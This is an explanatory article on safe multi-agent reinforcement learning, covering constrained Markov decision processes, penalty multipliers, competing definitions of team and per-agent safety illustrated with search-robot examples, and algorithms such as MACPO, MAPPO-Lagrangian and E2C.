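# Safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning: individual risk and the protection of the group

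## Learning agents, rewards and safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, applies this method to several programs that act in the same environment, such as the controllers of a drone fleet or of the robots in a warehouse. MARL safety researchers want to know how much damage a team may do or suffer while pursuing a high score, and how to train the team to stay within that limit.

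The program that acts is the *agent*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, usually partly at random, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

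A good move may pay off only much later, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Two runs of the same policy can give different returns because every step involves chance. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore to find the policy π with the highest expected return J(π), which is the average return over possible runs.

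### Three robots in a damaged building

As an example, three robots search a building for survivors after an earthquake. Each can move to the next room, scan the room it is in, or wait. Weak floors and falling debris can disable a robot, which then can't move or transmit for the rest of the search, while the other two continue. The team receives a shared reward for finding survivors.

This is a cooperative Markov game. All the agents act at once, and their actions together (the joint action) determine both the next state and one reward that every agent receives. The *joint policy* is the set of rules by which all the agents choose their actions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the probability of a joint action in its test environments as the product of the probabilities of the agents' individual actions, so in a given state, no agent's choice depends on what the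 others are choosing at that moment.

That version lets every agent see the full state, but real search robots would see little beyond their own rooms. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats this harder case as the standard one. Each agent acts on the history of its own observations and actions, while the team still shares one reward. The computation needed to find the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but for a team with partial views it grows, in the worst case, roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Nobody solves large versions exactly, so the joint policies engineers deploy are approximations, and their safety needs to be checked.

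### Why safety gets its own number

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against handling safety through penalties in the reward, which here would mean subtracting points from the team's reward when a robot breaks. The designers would have to choose the size of the penalty, and they cannot work out before training which size corresponds to a requirement like "lose at most one robot in twenty searches". If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing useful, such as avoiding damage by never leaving the entrance. Ray and colleagues also expected safety rules to transfer better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

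Critics of this approach object that somebody still has to write the safety rule, and that a badly written rule leaves the agent as dangerous as before. Ray and colleagues answered that the techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for safety costs. That is fair, but much of the objection remains, because limiting the wrong quantity doesn't protect anyone.

Keeping the two apart gives the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe as the prevalent formalism in the field. Alongside the reward, the environment issues a *safety cost* at each step, a number that the designers charge when something unsafe happens. The task is then to

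maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, the discounted safety cost, and d is the limit. In the environments of Ji and colleagues, a robot pays a cost for entering a hazardous area, for example, or for touching a fragile vase. Their team version gives each agent its own costs and its own limits while the reward stays common. An agent's cost there depends on the state and on its own action, though its teammates still affect it, because they help to determine which states come up. One could equally put a single limit on the whole team, which is a different problem with different answers.

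A limit on J_C can allow more failures than it appears to, because discounting gives late failures less weight. Suppose the cost is 1 on entering a failure state, from which there is no return, and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that J_C is then close to the probability of failure. But with γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 adds only 0.37 to J_C, so a limit of 0.05 would admit a policy that fails at that step in more than 13% of its runs.

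An expected value also doesn't show how widely outcomes vary around it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists stricter forms, including caps on the cost of every step and chance constraints, which require that the probability of a bad event not exceed a stated level. Another option is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst stated fraction of cases. Limits on expected value remain the most common, probably because they are mathematically convenient. With such limits, the problem for a small environment with known rules becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

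### The multiplier

Large problems need something else, and the usual tool is a *multiplier*, written λ. It is a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls once the policy meets it. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the penalised score J(π) − λJ_C(π), and then the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

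where η is a small step size. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as a price on breaking the limit.

For example, a single delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short one has an expected return of 10 and an expected safety cost of 4, while the long one has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 1, the step size is 0.1, and λ starts at zero. The robot always takes the route with the better penalised score, or the long one if they tie.

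| Round | λ | Score, short route | Score, long route | Route taken | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | short | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 6 | short | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 | short | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | short | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | long | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | long | 0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | long | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | short | 4 |

From round 4 on, the pattern repeats every four rounds, with one short trip and three long ones. The average cost is 1, exactly the limit, and the average return is 7, the highest any policy can achieve within the limit. The robot could get the same averages by choosing the short route at random a quarter of the time. No fixed penalty weight would lead the robot to this mixture. With a weight below 1, it always takes the short route and breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it always takes the long route and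 leaves some of its allowance unused. At exactly 1, all mixtures score the same.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for using limits rather than fixed penalties in deep learning generally. They prove a similar failure for a one-variable problem in which every fixed penalty weight leads to one extreme or the other. They also report that adjusting a fixed penalty until at least half of a neural network's weights were zero took seven training runs, where a constrained method can do it in one. Their less mathematical point about accountability, which I find at least as strong, is that loosening a stated limit is visible, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. They do not extend the argument to soft preferences, for which a penalty may be suitable.

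The table also shows the multiplier's weakness. The robot breaks the limit in each of the first four rounds, and if training stops at round 8, the resulting robot breaks it on every trip. In real training the swings are less regular. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this overshoot and damped it with terms from control engineering that react to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, reported cutting violations by up to 74% with another controller, which suggests that the earlier versions still allowed many violations.

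### Training together, acting apart

The most common arrangement for a team of robots is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state of the simulated building and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. A central controller could in principle receive every robot's observations and issue every action, but it would depend on a radio link, which would be the first thing to fail in a damaged building. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition and counts as centralised training any use of information or coordination during learning that the agents lack later. In one widespread form, a network called a critic, used only during training, estimates from all the agents' information how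 well the team is doing, and the algorithm uses those estimates to improve a separate policy for each agent.

Training one central controller and splitting it up afterwards seldom works, because its choices for one robot may depend on what another robot sees. A central controller also has far more possible policies than a set of separate controllers. In Amato's example of four agents with four actions each, five possible observations and ten steps, the number of possible sets of separate policies has about 23.5 million digits. The number of possible central policies is so large that its digit count is itself a 29-digit number.

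Separate policies also create a coordination problem. Suppose two robots can clear a blocked doorway by pushing from the same side, either left or right. Each robot estimates on its own that the two sides are equally good, so one may push from the left and the other from the right.

Learning side by side causes a further difficulty. From one robot's position, the chance that action aᵢ leads from state s to state s′ is an average over what its teammates might do:

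Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over everything they could do. The building's own rules, P, stay fixed. But π₋ᵢ changes whenever the teammates learn, so the robot's surroundings change with it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this as the moving target problem and adds that it gets worse the less the agents know of each other's policies, which is one reason for training them centrally. In Amato's account, agents that learn separately and treat each other as part of the environment may never settle on stable policies at all.

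An agent's safety record can therefore go out of date even if the agent itself doesn't change. A robot may learn early on that it can drive straight through a narrow doorway because a teammate hangs back. If the teammate later learns to use the doorway too, the robots start to collide. Freezing all the policies after training removes this source of change, but losing a robot introduces another. When a team of three loses one robot, the policies of the other two are poorly prepared for working as a pair if training seldom included such losses.

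### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

A learning agent has to try different actions, and some of them will be unsafe. Two algorithms might produce equally safe final policies even though one wrecked far more robots during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the average safety cost over all of training, along with the final policy's performance and its compliance with the safety limits.

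Training in simulation is the obvious way to avoid unsafe actions while an agent learns. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a 2026 paper, compares this with training in the real environment, counting each step onto grass as unsafe. A standard algorithm training in the real environment took roughly 50,000 unsafe steps before it reached its best performance. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator took none during training, because their actions there were only simulated.

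A policy that stays within its safety limit in a simulated building can exceed it in the real one if the floors are weaker or the wheels slip more. *SPiDR* (2025) links violations after deployment to uncertainty about this gap between simulation and reality. It trains the policy on many randomised versions of the simulator and adds an estimate of the gap to the safety cost, which makes the policy more cautious where the simulator is least reliable.

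Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add a test before deployment. An older policy, already known to be safe, keeps running in the real environment while engineers record its safety costs. They weight each recorded cost by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, relative to the older one. If the new policy was twice as likely to take the first action and half as likely to take the second, the weight after two steps is 2 × ½ = 1. From the weighted costs they compute an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost, and they deploy the policy only if the bound is within the limit. They divide a fixed allowance for error across the whole sequence of tests, and when a new policy passes a test, they reuse that test's share in later ones. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy therefore stays within the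 allowance, regardless of the number of updates or the quality of the simulator. The guarantee assumes that the weights stay below a known ceiling; if they exceed it, the bound can be too low.

Tangri and Calliess work with a single agent. For a team, the weights would multiply across agents as well as across steps. If three robots are each twice as likely to take their recorded action under the tested policy as under the policy that produced the data, the weight for a single step is 8. The test would probably need far more data as the team grows.

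Adjustment can also continue after deployment. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) keep the trained network's weights fixed and update only a multiplier after each episode, raising it when the observed cost was over budget and lowering it when the cost was under. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Average cost fell in all five test environments, and final return fell in four. The method does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget. Its predictor covers only the cost of the next step, so it can miss delayed costs, as when a robot walks onto a weak floor and may fall through only several steps later.

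## What it means for a team to be safe

A single robot counts as safe if its expected safety cost stays within a limit. For a team, the designers also have to decide whose costs to include and which events to treat as failures. Published work defines team safety in at least five ways, and the same two plans can rank in opposite orders under different definitions.

### Five definitions

The most common definition uses *per-agent limits*. Write Jᵢ(π) for the expected safety cost of agent i under the joint policy π, and dᵢ for that agent's ceiling. The team is safe if

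Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate limit for each agent but lets that agent's cost depend on what all the agents do, so one robot can incur a cost because another drove into it. The benchmark of Ji and colleagues works this way.

A *team limit on expected cost* replaces the separate ceilings with a single one, D, on a shared cost:

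J_team(π) ≤ D.

If the shared cost is the sum of the agents' costs, the limit becomes J₁(π) + … + Jₙ(π) ≤ D. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares such limits with per-agent ones. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also gives the team one cost and one budget. Its cost is the undiscounted size of the worst violation in an episode, so a late crash counts as much as an early one.

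The designers may care about the probability of failure instead of the expected cost. A *team limit on the chance of any failure* is a chance constraint:

Pr(at least one agent fails) ≤ δ.

Ono and Williams plan under a limit of this kind in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022) applies such a limit to vehicles that share a single risk budget at an intersection.

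A *limit on mission failure* has the same form but concerns a different event:

Pr(the group's task fails) ≤ ε.

*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) starts from the observation that a team can often carry on after losing a robot. On this view, a loss matters only if it contributes to the task's failure, though the paper's planner still minimises expected losses alongside other goals.

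The closest example in reinforcement learning measures mission success without setting a limit on failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors while the simulator permanently disabled drones at random. A mission succeeded if the team visited every sensor in time. Across three training conditions and three failure rates, between 98.9% and 99.7% of missions succeeded. In a further test with five drones, a policy trained on teams of varying size still had a high success rate when the failure probability was 1 per step. At that setting, four of the five drones are lost after the first step, and the simulator never disables the last one. Most of those missions were successes under the mission-failure definition, although the team lost 80% of its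 members. The reward is based on sensors and delays and has no term for lost drones.

The strictest definition is *zero violation*, which requires that no agent be unsafe at any time. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, give each agent a function hᵢ of its observation that is positive exactly when the agent is unsafe. They then require

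hᵢ ≤ 0 for every agent at every step.

If robots must stay at least half a metre apart, for instance, hᵢ could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest teammate. At 0.7 metres hᵢ is −0.2 and the robot is safe, but at 0.4 metres hᵢ is 0.1, and one such step makes the whole run unsafe.

### Two plans for the same search

Suppose the three robots searching the damaged building can finish with two members but not with one, so the mission fails if two or more are lost. In Plan A, the robots share the dangerous work equally, and each has a 4% chance of being lost. In Plan B, one robot scouts ahead, which raises its own chance of being lost to 20% but lowers the chance for each of the others to 1%. Assume that the losses are independent, although dependence can change the results a great deal.

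| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest chance of loss for one robot | 4% | 20% |
| Expected number of losses | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Chance of losing at least one robot | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Chance of losing two or more (mission failure) | 0.47% | 0.41% |

The expected number of losses is the sum of the three risks. All three robots survive Plan A with probability 0.96³ = 0.885 and Plan B with probability 0.8 × 0.99² = 0.784, which leaves the chances of any loss in the table. For mission failure in Plan A, the calculation is

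3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ = 0.0047.

In Plan B, the team loses the scout and at least one other robot with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.0040, and loses both other robots but keeps the scout with probability 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0001. The total is 0.0041.

Plan B is worse on every measure except mission failure. A limit of 5% per robot would allow Plan A and rule out Plan B, while a limit of 0.45% on mission failure would do the reverse. Neither plan meets a zero-violation requirement.

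Plan B does better on mission failure because the mission fails only if at least two robots are lost, and the scout's teammates are rarely lost. But if the true risk to each of the other two robots is 1.2% instead of 1%, the chance of mission failure under Plan B rises to 0.49%, and Plan B becomes worse than Plan A on every measure. Engineers would need about 10,000 recorded trips to estimate a 1% risk to within 0.2 percentage points. Few teams of search robots will ever have that much data, so I'd call the two plans tied on mission failure, with Plan A ahead on everything else.

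The conflict between the measures does not depend on these particular numbers. For a team of three,

expected losses = Pr(at least one) + Pr(at least two) + Pr(all three).

If two plans have the same expected losses, the one with the lower chance of any loss must therefore be more likely to lose at least two robots, or more likely to lose all three. Sharing risk equally makes both a search with no losses and a search with several losses more likely than putting all the risk on one robot. If Plan A's entire 12% fell on one robot, the chance of any loss would rise from 11.5% to 12%, but the chance of mission failure would fall from 0.47% to zero.

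### Which definitions imply which

Per-agent limits guarantee a team limit if they add up to it. When every Jᵢ is at most dᵢ, the team total is at most d₁ + … + dₙ, so three limits of 0.04 guarantee a total of no more than 0.12. In their comparison, Aydeniz and colleagues gave each agent an equal share of the team's threshold.

A team can meet its limit while one of its members exceeds a per-agent limit. If the scout has a 10% chance of loss and its two teammates 1% each, the team meets its limit of 0.12, but the scout's risk is two and a half times a per-agent limit of 0.04, and it bears five-sixths of the expected harm. A team limit therefore allows every joint policy that the matching per-agent limits allow, as well as uneven ones like this. The best achievable return is at least as high under the team limit, but each member's risk is limited only by the allowance for the whole team.

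The same addition works for probabilities. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) proves that if the failure limits on separate requirements sum to no more than Δ, the chance of breaking any of them is at most Δ. The reason is Boole's inequality,

Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B),

which holds whether or not the events are independent. For Plan A, it gives a bound of 12%, close to the true 11.5%.

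*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) applies the inequality across time for a single agent. The chance that an agent ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps it spends in one, so an undiscounted limit on that number also limits the probability of failure. However, a low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot enters a hazardous area in 1% of its runs and then stays for 50 steps. Its failure probability is 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Engineers who want at most a 5% chance of failure, and who enforce this with a limit of 0.05 on expected unsafe steps, would reject this robot even though its failure probability is a fifth of the maximum they allow. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains that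 an expected-cost limit can imply a probability limit if the cost is suitably chosen, but that the two are not equivalent.

If a mission can fail only through lost robots, its chance of failure is no greater than the chance of losing at least one robot. If failure requires at least two losses, the chance of failure is also at most half the expected number of losses, because every failed mission loses at least two robots. For Plan A this second bound is 6%, far above the actual 0.47%, but a team with the same expected losses whose robots always broke down in pairs would reach it. Missions can also fail without any damage. Three robots that wait at a structurally sound entrance until time runs out satisfy the other four definitions but find no survivors.

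A team that has no unsafe events meets any limit on those events, whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole team. A team limit of zero is also the same as a limit of zero for each agent, because safety costs are never negative and can only add up to zero if each one is zero. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses this by defining the team's safe states as those in which every agent is safe, and proves that the team is safe if each agent keeps to its own constraints. The dispute over individual and team safety is therefore about how to divide risk among agents when some risk is allowed.

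Even with that agreement, an agent may be unable to ensure safety alone. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety of one agent's action may depend on how the others behave. The method gives each agent its own obligation, chosen so that all the obligations together imply the rule for the whole team. Each agent can then rely on the others to meet theirs.

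### Does safety belong to the team?

Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in cooperative learning is "inherently a team-level concept". Their example is a collision between two agents that causes the whole team to fail. They state the argument in a sentence, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The agents share one task and one reward, so they succeed or fail together.
2. An unsafe event that involves only some agents can make the task fail for all of them.
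3. Unsafe events often depend on what several agents do at once, so a cost based on one agent's action can't describe them properly.
4. A safety limit should apply to the group that causes the harm and suffers from it.

If all four premises hold, the limit should apply to the team. The formal definitions of cost reflect the premise about joint causes, since an agent's individual cost depends on the state and its own action, while the team cost depends on the joint action.

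When two robots meet in a narrow doorway, whether they collide depends on both, so neither can fully control its own risk. The cost must therefore take several agents into account, but the limit need not cover the whole team. *Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) limits the probability that each agent leaves its permitted region and, separately, the probability that each pair breaks the rules that govern their interaction. Three robots need three pair limits and ten robots need 45, so a single team limit is simpler for large teams. However, pair limits prevent the collision risk from being concentrated in one pair.

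Collisions also complicate adding up limits. Designers may count a crash once for the team or once for each robot involved. If they use the first method for the team limit and the second for per-agent limits, six crashes between pairs of robots count as 6 toward the team limit but as 12 in total toward the per-agent limits. Dividing the team limit by the number of agents then makes the per-agent limits stricter than intended.

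The case for defining safety at the level of the team is stronger when robots share a load. Zheng and colleagues consider robots that carry a rigid payload together. If the payload hits an obstacle, the crash is hard to attribute to any one robot because they all carry the payload, so a limit on each robot's own accidents might not count the crash.

Battery damage, by contrast, is better treated as an individual risk. A robot that drives too hard overheats its own battery, and a cost based on that robot's state and action describes this well. The team may suffer later if the battery dies, but the task reward already covers that. A team limit could permit the damage it was supposed to prevent. Suppose that two minutes of overheating do a battery no harm and six minutes ruin it. Under a team limit of six minutes, three robots could safely use two minutes each, but one robot could also use all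 six and ruin its battery. Teammates can affect the risk by leaving one robot with all the heavy work, but the limit should still apply to each battery.

Now suppose one of the robots is carrying an injured person out of the building. With a team limit of 0.12 expected losses, a joint policy could give that robot a 10% chance of loss and compensate by keeping the other two very safe, but their safety does not help the passenger. The premise that everyone succeeds or fails together applies at most to the robots, not to the passenger, who is not a member of the team.

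The designers could assign a penalty of 100 to losing the robot with the passenger and 1 to losing either of the others. A team limit of 0.12 would then keep the passenger's risk at or below 0.12%. But that risk could still rise whenever the other robots became safer, because they would use less of the limit. A separate limit for the passenger avoids this.

In some cases, there is no need to choose between individual and team safety. Aydeniz and colleagues treat individual and team limits as equivalent in two of their test environments, where agents control different joints of the same robot. The agents share one body, so damage to any part of it affects them all.

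I think the argument shows that safety costs often need to be joint, and that a team limit makes sense when the members are interchangeable and the harms add up. But "inherently" is too strong. Higher rewards under a team limit wouldn't justify the claim either, because they don't determine which members or bystanders deserve protection of their own. Designers can also use both kinds of limit. Zheng and colleagues allow separate individual limits, each with its own multiplier, alongside the shared one.

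### The case for allowing no violations

Any limit on average harm permits some harm, and it may permit harm that nobody would knowingly accept. A team limit of one expected loss per search allows a joint policy that destroys the same robot every time. It also allows rare disasters. If all three robots cross the same floor together and it collapses in 4% of searches, each robot has a 4% chance of loss and the team has 0.12 expected losses, as in Plan A. The chance of any loss is 4%, which is lower than in Plan A, but the chance of mission failure is also 4%, more than eight times as high as in Plan A, and every failure destroys the whole team. A limit on CVaR would give more weight to such cases, though it would still allow some losses.

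Zhang and colleagues reject limits on average violation for robots and assert that real applications always require zero violation. This is plausible for some hazards, such as excessive motor torque, where Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding the limit even once can irreversibly damage the hardware. But it is too strong as a claim about all robots, since people routinely send robots into places where some may be destroyed.

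Setting the limit to zero also undermines the multiplier. Its update adds η(J_C − d) to the penalty weight, and with d = 0 and costs that are never negative, this amount can't be negative. The weight rises whenever a violation occurs and never comes down again. Zhang and colleagues identify this growth as a cause of unstable training. Their alternative, Def-MARL, treats the task as a cost to keep low and introduces a task budget z. For many values of z, it trains the joint policy to make

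max{worst safety violation, task cost − z}

as small as possible. If the result is zero or less, the policy is safe and also within its budget. The worst violation is the highest value of hᵢ for any agent at any step, so good behaviour by two robots cannot make up for a violation by the third.

After training, each robot finds the smallest budget at which it predicts that it will not violate its safety constraints. In theory, the whole team then uses the largest of these budgets. If three robots find values of 5, 6 and 9, they all use 9, because a smaller budget would be unsafe for the third robot. In simulation, the robots performed about as well when each used its own value.

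Three small drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, and they did so safely from all 16 starting positions. In simulation, a policy trained with 8 agents also controlled much larger groups. The share of agents that stayed safe for an entire run was 99.8% with 32 agents, 99.6% with 128 and 99.5% with 512.

Those nearly constant percentages are shares of safe agents, while the paper's definition of safety applies to the whole team. With 32 agents, a 99.8% rate means about 0.06 unsafe agents per run. With 512 agents, a 99.5% rate means about 2.6. Unless the violations were concentrated in a few runs, most runs with 512 agents were unsafe by the paper's definition. The share of safe agents is a suitable measure for per-agent limits, but zero violation is better measured by the share of runs in which no agent was unsafe.

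The main objection to the strict definition is that zero violation may be impossible. Zhang and colleagues consider only starting states outside the unsafe set, but a violation may already be unavoidable from such a state. A robot moving toward a wall at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second, needs one metre to stop. If it starts half a metre from the wall, it is not yet unsafe, but no policy can prevent a collision. Chance can also make zero violation impossible. If any floor in the building might collapse, a robot that enters always faces some risk, and if debris can also fall at the entrance, so does a robot that waits outside.

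The formulation of Zhang and colleagues leaves out chance of this kind because each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state. They acknowledge that the framework ignores noise, disturbances and communication delays, and that the theoretical guarantee of safety requires optimal training, which real training doesn't achieve. Limits above zero can also be unattainable, and Kushwaha and colleagues explicitly assume that some policy meets theirs, but a limit of zero is much harder to meet. When no policy can meet it, the definition alone makes a 1% chance of losing a robot and a 90% chance equally unacceptable, so it can't help someone choose between them.

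An intermediate option, described by Wachi and colleagues, allows some cost but requires every run to stay within the budget, with probability 1. For example, a battery could overheat for up to two minutes in any search, but never for longer. A controller can enforce this step by step by tracking how much of the allowance remains. After 90 seconds of overheating, the battery has 30 seconds left. Good runs therefore can't offset a bad one, and the limit suits harms that build up gradually. Wachi and colleagues add that requirements with probability 1 usually reduce the reward. Such requirements may again be impossible to meet for a falling ceiling, where it is more honest to state a limit on the probability of failure than to promise there will be none.

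## Training a team under one shared safety limit

Per-agent limits fix in advance how much harm each agent may cause or suffer, while under a team limit, training determines how the allowed harm is divided among the agents. Researchers developed methods for per-agent limits first, and methods for team limits reuse most of their components.

### One limit per agent

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two methods for per-agent limits, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both use the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return of the current policy in the same state. Safety costs have advantages too, and a positive one is bad because it means the action is expected to lead to more cost than following the current policy.

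The agents update their policies one at a time, in a random order that changes every round. Take the two robots that can clear a doorway only by pushing from the same side. Suppose the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and each robot picks a side by coin toss, so the expected return is 0.5. If both robots evaluate the sides at once, neither side has an advantage for either robot. But if robot 1 goes first and chooses the left, the left then has an advantage of 0.5 for robot 2. The advantage of the joint action "both left" is the sum of robot 1's advantage, 0, and robot 2's, 0.5. The same addition works for any number of agents. If every agent in turn chooses an update whose expected advantage isn't negative, and the policies change only a little, the team's return can't fall.

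For safety, Gu and colleagues give a bound on how far agent i's expected cost can rise in one round:

Jᵢ(new) ≤ Jᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + νᵢ(D₁ + … + Dₙ).

Lᵢ is the expected cost advantage of agent i's new policy while its teammates keep their old ones. Each D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between one agent's old and new policies in the state where they differ most, and it is zero if the policies are identical. The factor νᵢ is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times agent i's largest cost advantage. Each agent may choose only policies that keep the right-hand side within its own limit and leave enough room for its teammates to stay within theirs. According to the paper's main theorem, a team that starts out safe and follows this rule stays within every limit in every round, and its return never falls.

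The safety half of the theorem can fail when one robot's cost depends on another robot's actions. Suppose robot 2 can take a shortcut that brings rubble down in robot 1's corridor, and robot 1 then incurs a cost of 1 at the next step whatever it does. Robot 1's own actions don't affect its cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are L₁ and ν₁. The bound then implies that robot 1's expected cost can't rise, but it rises fiftyfold if robot 2 goes from taking the shortcut 1% of the time to taking it half the time.

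The proof extends a single-agent result that needs the cost advantage of the whole joint action, but it uses only the advantage of agent i's own action. This leaves out the harm that teammates do by changing the next state. Gu and colleagues themselves give an example of this harm, in which a car runs a red light and causes hazards for other cars later. Repairing the proof would mean treating costs as the paper already treats rewards, by adding up the advantages one agent at a time. Each agent would then have to check how its update affects every teammate's cost.

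Even a sound bound of this form would allow only tiny policy changes. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If a teammate's cost is 0.05 below its limit, an agent can change its policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.0000013. A robot that takes each of two actions half the time could shift those probabilities by about 0.08 percentage points per round.

The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average change instead of the largest one, and uses linear approximations of the costs. When an update still breaks a limit, the agent takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) adds that the guarantees assume known value functions (the expected return and cost from each state) and ignore that agents see only part of their surroundings. In practice, neural networks estimate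 these values with some error.

MAPPO-Lagrangian is a simpler method that gives each agent one multiplier for each of its safety costs. A clipping rule removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Each update resets the multipliers to zero and then adjusts them with a few gradient steps. The experiments used five, which Gu and colleagues found could be too few early in training. The 2022 review by Gu and colleagues describes MACPO as computationally demanding and MAPPO-Lagrangian as faster and easier to implement, but without a hard safety guarantee.

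In most of the original experiments, agents controlled different joints of one simulated body, such as an ant running between walls. In another task, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. Over five runs per method, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian soon brought safety costs to about zero, even when they started from unsafe policies, while three unconstrained methods kept breaking the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, but neither beat the best unconstrained method on any task. Most of these tests provide little evidence about separate robots with separate risks, because agents that share a body are all affected when it crashes.

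### One joint cost and one multiplier

E2C, the method of Aydeniz and colleagues, adapts MAPPO-Lagrangian to a team limit. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agents act for an episode and receive a joint reward and a joint safety cost.
2. Each agent receives a bonus for observations that are new to it.
3. The algorithm updates the team's single multiplier λ from the joint cost.
4. A single cost estimator, which uses the observations and actions of all agents, computes the cost advantage of each joint action.
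5. Each agent adjusts its own policy to increase the team's reward advantage minus λ times the joint cost advantage.

In the per-agent version, each agent has its own multiplier and cost estimator, and the estimator uses only local information. The joint estimator uses more information, but its input grows with the number of agents.

Under a safety limit, agents penalized for collisions may learn to stand still before they discover how to do the task. E2C counters this with a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Rewarding random actions is a more common remedy, but random movements near other robots cause collisions. In the rover tasks, E2C groups similar observations and divides 1 by the number of times the agent has seen that group in the episode, so the bonus for a fourth sighting is 1/4. It then scales the bonus by the value of the place the rover is observing. For more complex observations,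 the bonus is log(1 + d), where d is the distance to the fifth or tenth most similar observation so far.

### Does the cost bound cover simultaneous changes?

Aydeniz and colleagues extend the cost bound to a team limit:

J(new) ≤ J(old) + L(agent i's new policy) + ν(D₁ + … + Dₙ).

J is now the team's expected cost, and ν is computed from the largest advantage of any joint action. The final term includes policy changes by all agents, but L includes only agent i's change, with its teammates' policies held at their old values. The bound is valid if only agent i changes its policy, but it can fail when others change theirs too.

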